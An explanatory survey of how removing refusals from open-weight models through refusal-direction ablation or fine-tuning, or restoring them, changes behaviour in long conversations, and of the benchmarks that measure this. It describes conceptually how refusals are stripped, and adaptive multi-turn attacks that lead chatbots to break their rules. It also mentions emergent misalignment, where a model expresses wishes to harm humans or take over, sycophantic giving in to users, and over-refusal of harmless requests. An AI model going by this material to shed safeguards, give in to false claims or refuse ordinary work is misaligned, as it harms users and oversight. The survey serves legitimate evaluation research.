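# How Removing or Restoring Refusals Affects Language Models in Long Conversations, and How It Is Measured

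## What are safety-modified models, and what is multi-turn behaviour?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes in response to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. Many people alter models to stop them refusing requests, while others try to restore the refusals. A safety-modified model is one whose refusal behaviour has changed in either direction since release. Its original model is the version the developer released.

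The term "safety-modified models" follows *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The survey distinguishes these models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an unaltered model into complying within one conversation. Changing a model's weights can affect every reply, including those unrelated to harm, so it makes sense to ask what else has changed.

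Much of the use of these models is conversational. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on or recommend them. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and role-play was among the other uses. The usual tests, however, score a model's answer to a single question.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages and forum threads. Predicting what a speaker will write next is easier with some representation of who is speaking, so the model learns to write in the voice of many characters. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's weights so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. In *The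 Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the result as a single character, the Assistant, which post-training selects from these many characters and refines. They consider this description useful but are unsure how complete it is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible view after measuring the internal states of three open-weight models, and concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant.

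Such a character is called a persona, whether it is the default Assistant or a role that a user assigns. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A persona's behaviour can vary with the setting, so someone who writes formally to an employer and casually to friends still has only one. This makes personas hard to measure, because a change of tone in the fortieth reply may be a lapse or may be in character.

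Post-training teaches the Assistant to refuse some requests. The best-known reason for refusing is to prevent harm, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, list several others. Models also decline requests that lack necessary information, exceed their abilities, seek professional advice, or treat them as human. They decline some harmless requests too, an error called over-refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether a model refuses depends partly on the persona active at the time.

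### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is an arrow in that space from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one.

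They found such an arrow in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the activations, the model answered harmful requests it would otherwise have declined, and when they added it, the model declined even harmless ones. In one example, a model with the arrow added refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They named the arrow the refusal direction.

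Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, makes the erasure permanent. It edits the weights, without retraining, so that the network can no longer represent anything along that direction. The edit is meant to remove refusals and leave everything else unchanged. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of such models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

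The edit may not always be so clean. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the direction is unclear, and that it might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal. If so, deleting it could plausibly affect how a model writes a frightened character or a threatening scene, even though there is nothing to refuse. Their evidence that the model's personality survives is also thin, and they call it preliminary. They compared one edited model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, with its original on a sample of single harmless prompts and found the replies nearly indistinguishable. They also asked the edited model which of five requests it would accept. It gave the same list as the original, with incoherent reasons, so its description of itself no longer matched its behaviour. This mismatch matters little in a single answer, but it could matter more when a user questions a character about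 itself and builds on what it says.

Later results from Joad and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than a single direction. They computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of requests, in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the model they show in detail, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, but when the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. These included requests that treat the model as human, to which it tends to reply that it is not. An abliterated model may therefore still interrupt a role-play to say that it has no body.

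### Removal on purpose and by accident

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can also remove refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations. In the first, someone deliberately removes refusals by training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In the second, a developer adapts the model to an ordinary task and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

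Fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from benign data such as general instructions, coding exercises and school mathematics. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model that had declined to explain how to rob a bank began to explain it after training on general instructions, but still declined when trained for the same amount on mathematics problems instead. Chance also affected the results, since repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the share by up to 26 points.

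Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The distinction was still present in the activations, but the models acted on it less. Researchers can't determine from a refusal rate alone whether a model has lost the distinction or only acts on it less.

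How a model loses its refusals matters for conversation because each method changes something different. Ablation teaches the model nothing new. When fine-tuning removes refusals by accident, the model also picks up the style of the training data, perhaps the brisk manner of a coding exercise. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful answers also risks emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In the standard case, described by Marks and colleagues, a model learns to write insecure code in simple programming tasks and then expresses a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Their explanation is that training strengthens whatever character would have given the training answers, and someone who plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways. On that account, two models with the same refusal rate could have quite different characters,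 depending on how they lost their refusals.

### Two meanings of repair

Repairing these models can mean safety restoration, which brings back refusals of harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports doing this with a small amount of further training on safety examples. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes to do it without training, by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights.

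Quality recovery is later training that repairs abilities damaged by refusal removal while keeping the model just as compliant. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing refusals by ablation lowered scores on all but two of the harmless reasoning evaluations, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score.

Success at quality recovery is no evidence of success at safety restoration, or the reverse. After quality recovery, a model could match its original on every exam and still refuse nothing, while a model whose refusals were fully restored could still write worse prose than its original. A model that passed both checks could still behave differently from its original over forty messages, because neither exams nor lists of harmful requests test conversations of that length.

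### What a conversation adds

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The history is everything in the conversation so far. A system prompt is text placed before the first turn that contains instructions for the model, such as which character to play. The model has no memory of the conversation beyond this text. To write its tenth reply, it reads the system prompt, the nine earlier turns and the new message as one document, and extends it. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a short poem and then for another "in Spanish", a request that makes no sense without the turn before it.

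The model's own replies therefore become part of its input. If its third reply contains a slightly odd phrase, the input for every later reply includes that phrase.

In an invented role-play, the system prompt asks a model to be Marta, who keeps an oil-lit lighthouse in 1912 and talks in short, dry sentences. Her first reply fits the character. In the fourth turn, the user mentions that his brother Anton drowned last winter. In the twenty-second, Marta asks whether Anton will visit in the spring. A few turns later, the user asks how ships find the harbour in fog, and she answers with a bulleted list that includes satellite navigation. When the user insists that the lamp has always been electric, Marta tells him twice that it burns oil, but the third time she apologises and agrees with him. By the fortieth turn, every reply ends with the same image of gulls over black water.

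The model has forgotten a fact, broken character, given in to pressure and started to repeat itself. A single-question test would have recorded only the good first reply. Counting refusals would not have revealed any of these failures, because nobody asked for anything harmful. Persona fidelity is how well replies match the character's traits, knowledge and style. The bulleted list fails on both knowledge and style. Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character as the conversation goes on.

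The lamp example, in which the model gives in to an insistent user, is especially relevant to models without refusals. Contradicting a user and declining a request are different acts, but both require the model to withhold what the user wants. An edit aimed at refusals might therefore also weaken the model's tendency to contradict users, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Who asks, and who scores

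Few research groups can pay people to hold thousands of forty-turn conversations and read them all, so language models do most of this work. A user simulator is a model that plays the user, and a model judge is one that scores the replies against a written rubric. Lu and colleagues used both. Their simulated users included one in emotional distress, and in another part of the study a judge decided whether each reply played an assigned role fully, partly or not at all.

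A simulator may be more patient or predictable than a person, and a judge may misread a reply. Judges seem fairly dependable on narrow questions. In most of the comparisons that Cao and colleagues made, two judges from different model families agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied with a harmful request. But those were single answers of at most 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Whether Marta is still the same character after forty turns is a much less clearly defined question.

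The most common safety score is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Many papers call it the attack success rate, though that name fits jailbreaks better than models whose refusals have been removed. The compliance and refusal rates need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither. The judges in Cao and colleagues' study could also label an answer as incoherent or as a deflection, such as a lecture or a safe alternative. Cruder methods are even more likely to mislabel answers in role-play. One of the two measures that Arditi and colleagues used counts any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. If Marta said "I'm sorry" about Anton, that measure would count her condolences as a refusal.

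The central question is whether the difference between a matched pair, an original model and its modified version, grows, shrinks or changes in kind as the conversation lengthens, when both are run under identical conditions. It might grow because each model reads its own earlier replies, so small differences could build on one another. It might shrink if a long shared scenario and the same user's habits come to shape both models more than the edit does. It might change in kind if the models differ at first only in what they decline, and forty turns later in how readily they accept a user's false claim, such as that the lamp was always electric.

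## How do benchmarks test conversation and role-play over many turns?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, one of the best-known early tests of conversation. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including role-play. In one writing question, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its preferences matched those of people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

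The test has only two turns, too few for a character to drift. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has also become too easy, since leading models now score above 9 out of 10.

Newer benchmarks use longer conversations and differ mainly in who writes them. In a fixed-history test, researchers prepare the conversation through the last user message, including earlier replies attributed to the model, and score only the next reply. In a scripted test, such as MT-Bench, they prepare the user's messages and the model writes all the replies. In a live test, a user simulator reads each reply before writing the next message.

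If a model plays Marta, a lighthouse keeper whose brother has drowned, a fixed-history test might supply 21 finished turns and score only whether her next reply treats him as dead. A scripted test would have the model write all 22 replies, but the user's messages would be written in advance, so the user would ask about ships in fog even if Marta had just said something absurd. A simulated user could react to the absurd reply, but the conversation would then differ from model to model.

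### Fixed histories

A fixed history gives every model the same input, so apart from chance, any difference in the scored reply comes from the model. It also lets researchers compare a model's replies with and without the history. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether a poor reply late in a conversation occurs because the task is hard or because the conversation made it harder. It takes requests from AlpacaEval, an existing single-question test, and adds related requests before each one, for up to eight user turns in all. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies. The last request makes sense on its own, so the model can also answer it with no history. A judge, GPT-4.1, then compares the two answers. If the conversation makes no difference, each answer should win about half the time.

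Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better inside the conversation than outside it, with its in-conversation answer winning 53.2% of the comparisons. GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B's won 34.0%. A more conventional version of the test compares every model with GPT-4's single-turn answers. GPT-5 Chat still won 83.5% of those comparisons, so a strong model can do worse in conversation and still score highly on this version. The comparison of a model with itself doesn't correct for length, so a model that gives shorter answers late in a conversation can lose for that reason alone if the judge favours long ones.

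The design would suit a matched pair of models, one with refusals ablated. If ablation made a model slightly worse at everything, both of its answers would suffer, and comparing them would still isolate the conversation's effect.

Graf and colleagues also give a reason not to infer conversational quality from exam scores. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 66.7 to 61.4.

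In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) used the same kind of control on problems with a single correct answer. In one of their eight travel tasks, the model has to find the last train that arrives before sunset. It gets the timetable either in a stand-alone problem or at the end of a dialogue in which an assistant has just looked it up. Eight models were consistently less accurate in the dialogue version. Most of the loss came from the multi-turn form, but some came from giving the model a role to play and from requiring it to use tools. A role in the system prompt can therefore lower accuracy even when the task doesn't test how well the model plays a character.

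A drawback of a fixed history is that it removes the model's own mistakes. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *RMTBench*, a role-play benchmark, by running five models on the same user messages, once with each model's own replies in the history and once with ChatGPT-4o's. Using ChatGPT-4o's replies raised scores by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and by more for small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for expressing emotion in English, for example, rose from 60.7 to 79.0. The researchers attribute this to the weaker model using ChatGPT-4o's replies as examples to copy.

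This is a serious problem for comparing an original model with its modified version. Both would be continuing a third model's writing, which would pull them towards the same style. Differences that build up through each model's own replies could not appear.

### Scripted user messages

Ye and colleagues built Hy-MultiTurn from failures they had seen in a large Chinese chatbot. Its 209 tasks, all in Chinese, run from 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user complains early about cat hair on the couch. More than forty turns later, after talk of skincare and yoga, the user asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A model that recommends lilies fails, because lilies are toxic to cats.

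The tasks fall into six groups, which test whether a model can remember a casual remark, follow dozens of accumulated instructions, keep track of values that the user revises, pick out objects by several attributes at once, work out what "it" refers to far back in the conversation, and hold back from acting. Each task has a list of items that a program or a panel of three model judges marks as met or missed. One score gives partial credit, weighted by each item's importance, and a strict score requires every item. GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations, with 77.2% on the partial score but 41.1% on the strict one.

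The team picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were hard and distinguished well between models, so the strict figure doesn't measure how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

The tasks about holding back could test whether a model without refusals also gives in more easily on harmless matters, as Marta did about her lamp. In one task, the user sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine. Later the user provides an unsigned draft, urges the model to proceed, and asks for the quarantine plan, though the conditions still haven't been met. The right reply records what is still pending and does not produce the plan. All 22 configurations scored between 49.8% and 64.8% on these tasks, and extra reasoning before the reply helped less here than elsewhere. Researchers could run these tasks on a matched pair without compiling harmful requests.

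Hy-MultiTurn uses fixed histories, in which every model receives the same earlier replies, for its tasks about picking out objects and resolving references. In the other four groups of tasks, each model keeps its own replies, which can cause errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reported an outdated price after several revisions because its earlier replies had kept the old values in the history. In a side experiment with fixed histories, leaving out the model's replies reduced errors with revised values, but keeping them helped models remember casual remarks, such as one about a cat.

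Scripted messages are limited because the user never reacts to the model. The script does not answer a model's sensible questions, and it carries on when a character says something out of place, where a real user might object or play along. A scripted test therefore measures how a model copes with a prepared sequence of demands, but gives little evidence of whether it can recover from a mistake with a user's help.

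### Splitting one instruction across turns

A live simulator can react, although researchers usually restrict it tightly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each instruction from ordinary single-question tasks into pieces. In one school mathematics problem, the simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal, one at a time, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three.

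The simulator, a small OpenAI model, sees all the pieces, chooses the best fit at each point and rewords it to suit the conversation. The run ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, so the model often gets several attempts.

The researchers applied this to 600 instructions in six kinds of task and ran each one ten times on each of 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average than when models received the whole instruction at once, and every model did worse, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether the rewording caused the drop, the researchers also gave models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95.1% of the original level.

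Repeating each conversation ten times showed that the models lost more reliability than best-case ability. The researchers took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as a model's best-case ability, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Best-case ability fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, still left a gap of about 30 points in the two models they tried.

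Because of this spread in results, researchers comparing a matched pair would need to run each version of the model many times to tell the effect of the edit from chance. If they run each version once on an eight-turn task, and one solves it while the other fails, the difference is almost no evidence about the edit.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss partly to models that answer too early, guess at missing details and then keep relying on their own wrong attempts. Their best evidence comes from a variant in which the user restates everything in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on this variant and 90.9 when it received the same information in the bulleted list with no conversation before it, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

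The drop also appears in newer models, though it is somewhat smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the same team found a drop of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The model with the best single-turn score did not have the smallest loss.

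They then tested directly whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations the average score rose by only 0.027, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft presumably helps. Among tasks scored simply as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

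Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, most or all of which had gone badly, and found that removing the old replies helped much more than rerunning the last turn unchanged. So a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, but whether they help or harm depends on the task. Small differences between an original model and its modified version therefore don't necessarily grow as each one's replies accumulate in the conversation.

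Some researchers disagree about what the split-instruction test measures. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn answers largely closes the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that merely rewording the question into conversational clues lowers accuracy in some systems that look up documents before answering, so the bulleted-list control remains necessary. At least one model in that study kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

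These results suggest that the test measures something like a habit of answering too soon, and that training can change this habit. Removing refusals might change it too, since a model edited to comply more readily may also answer sooner instead of asking for missing information. The test already sorts each reply into categories that include clarification, refusal and answer attempt, so a matched-pair study could measure how early each version attempts an answer.

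### Letting the simulator talk freely

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator more freedom. Its benchmark, EYT-Bench, supplies the simulator with a user profile, a topic, a mood and a goal, and lets it talk with the tested model for up to ten turns. With each message, the simulator also records what the user is asking for, the unspoken need behind it (such as a wish for validation) and the user's emotion. The tested model has to guess these labels before it replies, under a separate prompt so that the guesses do not influence the reply. A judge scores each reply for empathy, fit with the user's profile and naturalness, and decides at the end whether the user reached the goal. Because the persona belongs to the user, the benchmark measures how well a model understands users rather than how well it plays a character.

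The team ran 3,400 dialogues with 17 models. The judge gave most models similar ratings. On one set of user profiles, 16 of the 17 scored between 64 and 77 out of 100 for empathy. The models differed far more in how accurately they guessed the unspoken need. On the set with long, free-text profiles, the weakest model guessed correctly about 8% of the time and the best about 80%. The researchers describe the difference as up to ninefold.

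They conclude that tracking intent separates leading models better than ratings do. But tracking intent may not matter much to users. Seed-2.0-Lite had the lowest accuracy on unspoken needs, yet the judge scored 89% of its users as reaching their goal, compared with 78% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest accuracy. The labels are also only one simulator's judgments. And the prompt printed in the appendix offers the tested model only seven of the simulator's eight categories of need, along with three emotions that the simulator never records. Some wrong guesses may therefore come from this mismatch.

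The benchmark's main idea is to keep the simulator, tested model and judge in separate model families, because judges may favour writing like their own. But in the main experiment, the same Gemini model is the simulator, the judge and one of the 17 models tested. When Gong and colleagues replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 46 dialogues, average scores fell by 11 to 13 points. They describe this as a general shift that preserves the ranking of models. But with only about four dialogues per model, the changes in empathy scores ranged from a 61-point fall for one model to a 31-point rise for another, which does not look like a uniform shift.

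GPT-5.5 was the only clear outlier on empathy, scoring 57. The researchers attribute this to how often it replied in the style of a refusal or of an agent carrying out a task. If they are right, removing refusals could raise a model's empathy score without improving anything else about how it converses.

### Playing a character

RMTBench, the role-play benchmark that tested borrowed replies, is a scripted test with 80 characters, from celebrities to invented figures with no name or background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user's side of the conversations in English and Chinese, and human inspectors reviewed it. Each character has two dialogues of about 20 turns or more, which the researchers made by joining four shorter conversations. The user may therefore switch abruptly from asking for advice to making insults, so these switches, as well as the dialogue's length, could cause a drop in performance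 in later turns.

Four of its seven scores apply throughout: expressing emotion, understanding the user's emotion, moving the plot forward and understanding the character. The other three, which apply only in particular scenes, cover whether the model remembers the user's preferences, whether it avoids revealing that it is an AI, and what Xiang and colleagues call security. For security, the model should recognise an inappropriate request, refuse it and steer the conversation elsewhere.

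The overall result is the plain average of the seven scores, which makes it misleading for a model without refusals. If a model's security score fell from 90 to zero because it lost all its refusals, its average would drop by about 13 points even if it played every character exactly as before. The English averages of all ten models lie within 16 points of one another, so that drop could move a model from the top of the table to near the bottom for a reason unrelated to acting. Anyone testing a safety-modified model should therefore report the seven scores separately.

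*DMT-RoleBench* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that acts as an interviewer. It starts from one of 996 prepared combinations of role, topic and purpose, such as checking whether the model keeps to what the character would know. It then writes each question in response to the character's last reply. The roles are Chinese and include fictional characters, historical figures, companions and game characters. A judge model marks every reply as good or bad on up to ten of 14 measures, depending on the role.

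All seven tested models scored lower as the conversations grew longer, which the researchers call intuitive. Their scoring rule guarantees much of this decline. On most measures, once a reply is bad, every later reply in that conversation also counts as bad, on the grounds that a disappointed user would probably leave. The score at any turn is therefore the share of conversations with no bad reply up to that point. A model with a constant 3% chance of a bad reply at each turn would score 97% after one turn and about 74% after ten (0.97^10), even though its role-play had not become worse.

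The rule is a reasonable way to estimate how many users would still be satisfied. It cannot show persona drift, because it does not distinguish a model that gives bad replies more and more often from one that gives them at a steady rate. Researchers would need the raw marks for each turn to tell the two apart. The rule would also make a small constant difference between an original model and its modified version appear to grow as the conversation gets longer. With a 1% chance of a bad reply at each turn instead of 3%, the score after ten turns would be about 90%, so a gap of 2 points at the first turn would widen to about 16.

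RoleMRC, another role-play benchmark, includes items in which a character should decline a question that lies outside its knowledge or ability. For example, Marta should not explain satellite navigation in 1912, because declining is part of playing her well. If a model stopped declining such questions, a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would not detect the change, and a test that treats every refusal as a failure would give the model a higher score. These items are therefore among the most useful for checking whether removing refusals affects more than it should.

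### Whether the judges agree with people

All of these role-play scores come from model judges, which have known biases. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers to the same question, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The researchers suggest running each comparison in both orders and calling it a tie when the verdicts conflict. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. These models are old, but the checks are easy to run, and a study with a new judge should repeat them. Removing refusals might well change the length of a model's replies, and a judge biased toward longer answers would then score them higher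 or lower even if their quality stayed the same.

The evidence on role-play itself is mixed. Xiang and colleagues drew 500 dialogues and had three trained annotators decide which of two replies was better on each of the four general scores. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with the majority vote 78% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with it 77 to 84% of the time. The annotators' rates are inflated because each one's vote helped to make the majority. The judge is also one of the ten tested models. The annotators did not check security, staying in character or remembering preferences, which the researchers considered straightforward.

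Yuan and colleagues trained their own judge on labels from crowd workers and report over 95% agreement with those labels. GPT-4-Turbo recognised good replies about as well as their judge but missed more of the bad ones, so using it as the judge would make every model look steadier than it is.

RP-Bench found much less agreement between model judges and people. The rank correlations between the judges' results and community votes on role-play were between −0.31 and −0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Values this close to zero suggest that the two rankings were nearly unrelated, and they are only weak evidence that judges prefer the models people dislike. The votes are also an imperfect standard, because the volunteers who cast them may differ from other users and may not have applied the judge's criteria. RMTBench's annotators had an hour of training on the same definitions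 its judge used, which probably explains part of the difference. A judge can apply a rubric about as well as a trained person and still fail to predict which character people enjoy talking to.

The most worrying result for measuring change over a conversation is that the judge scored late turns more leniently than early ones in a small pilot by Gong and colleagues. Five people scored 59 turns from ten dialogues. The judge's empathy scores correlated well with theirs (0.87), but its naturalness scores less so (0.58). Its scores were also higher than theirs, by 3.6 points out of 100 in early turns and 10 points in late ones. In the main experiment, 16 of the 17 models had higher empathy scores after the second turn, typically by about 10 points. If the pilot is right, more than half of that improvement could come from the judge's greater leniency in late turns.

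The true error could be larger, because the five people could see the judge's scores as they worked, which may have moved their own scores closer to the judge's. If the judge overrated both models in a matched pair by the same amount, the error would cancel out. In the pilot, the amount varied between models, and the judge overrated Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 16 points. A study of long conversations would therefore need human scores for both versions of a model, from early and late turns.

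None of the studies in the table below included a safety-modified model. Their published scores are for original models and a few versions with extra conversational training, so they don't measure how removing refusals or restoring safety affects a conversation.

| Test | Turns | Source of user messages | What is scored | Human validation | Safety-modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | 2 | Script | Overall quality | About 3,000 expert votes | None |
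| TurnWise, Graf and colleagues | Up to 8 | Fixed history | Last reply against a single-turn answer | 100 conversations checked for coherence | None |
| Travel problems, Kartáč and colleagues | Varies by task | Fixed history | Correct answer | 5,760 extracted answers checked | None |
| Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues | 12–76 | Script; fixed history in two of six groups | Checklist of requirements | Spot checks of scoring | None |
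| Split instructions, Laban and colleagues | Varies by task | Simulator with prepared pieces | Correctness or quality of the answer | Several hundred conversations checked for simulator errors | None |
| EYT-Bench, Gong and colleagues | Up to 10 | Simulator | Intent, empathy, fit with user, naturalness, goal reached | Five people, 59 turns | None |
| RMTBench, Xiang and colleagues | About 20 or more | Script | Seven role-play scores, including refusing | Three annotators, 500 dialogues, four scores | None |
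| DMT-RoleBench, Yuan and colleagues | Varies, with a maximum | Simulator as interviewer | 14 measures, good or bad at each turn | Over 95% agreement with crowd workers | None |

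## How is safety tested over many turns, and what do the scores mean for a model that no longer refuses?

A single-request safety test sends a model one harmful request and records whether it complies. A test over many turns can also catch a model that refuses at first but complies later, and replies that are harmful only because of what the user said earlier. If a user tells Marta in the third turn that he has stopped eating and in the tenth that he no longer sees anyone, a cheerful answer about fog signals is a poor reply, though it would be harmless on its own. Some harms, such as manipulation by a companion character, arise only within a relationship.

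### Simulated companions

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models that play friends, partners or mentors. Language models generated its 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech and self-harm to control and infidelity. Each setting specifies the user's background and mood, a companion suited to that user, a recent event that brings them together, and one harmful behaviour to look for, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial.

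The user simulator is told which behaviour is being tested and keeps pushing the model towards it. The tested model receives only its character description and the conversation so far. A judge then reads the whole dialogue and labels it safe or unsafe according to the worst reply. This rule suits serious harm, because kind replies don't undo one that encourages a user to hurt himself, and an average would hide that reply.

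The researchers tested ten models in every setting, with separate runs at four dialogue lengths. On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. At seven turns, the rates ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that read images as well as text, also found more harmful replies in longer dialogues.

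Scoring each dialogue by its worst reply, as with DMT-RoleBench, makes it likely that the share rated unsafe will rise somewhat with length. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of the seven-turn dialogues would have been unsafe (1 − 0.902^7). The actual figure was much lower, probably in part because some settings are harder than others and a model that responds safely to the first message often does so to the next. The increase is therefore not evidence that the models became less safe from one turn to the next.

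Liao and colleagues also found that 16% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues first became unsafe at turn one and 44% only after turn three. Failures may have begun earlier than these figures suggest. The figures imply that about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues were unsafe at the first reply, about half the rate in the one-turn dialogues, even though the simulator had the same instructions for its first message in both. The judge may have quoted a later, worse reply, because it had to quote evidence for its label but did not have to find the earliest lapse.

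The choice of user simulator strongly affects the unsafe rate. In a trial on 130 settings with three tested models, the overall unsafe rate was 5% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 19% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The researchers chose Gemini for the main experiment because it exposed the most failures. In the same trial, the judge agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scores therefore seem to be a good record of how models behave under this kind of pressure, but they don't estimate how often real users meet harm.

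### Breaking a company's rules

Some safety tests check whether a model follows rules against requests that are not harmful in themselves. For *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 policies of the kind a business might give its chatbot. A school's assistant, for example, might have to decline to edit students' essays. They put each policy in the system prompt and tested about 1,100 of the policies' rules in three ways. The model received a single prohibited request, a prohibited request after two to four permitted ones, or an adaptive conversation of up to seven turns in which other models planned how to lead it into breaking the rule. A judge scored violations from 1 to 5, and the table counts only clear violations, scored 5.

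| Clear violations (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Simple multi-turn | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive | 25.1 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

A few ordinary turns before the prohibited request made little difference, except to Llama 3.1 8B. The adaptive conversations made a large difference, but part of it comes from how the researchers counted violations. They made up to five attempts on each rule and counted the rule as broken if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per attempt. The judge was also less reliable here than in CompanionSafe. On a small sample of GPT-4o's replies, the judge's agreement with people was 0.51, compared with 0.73 between two people.

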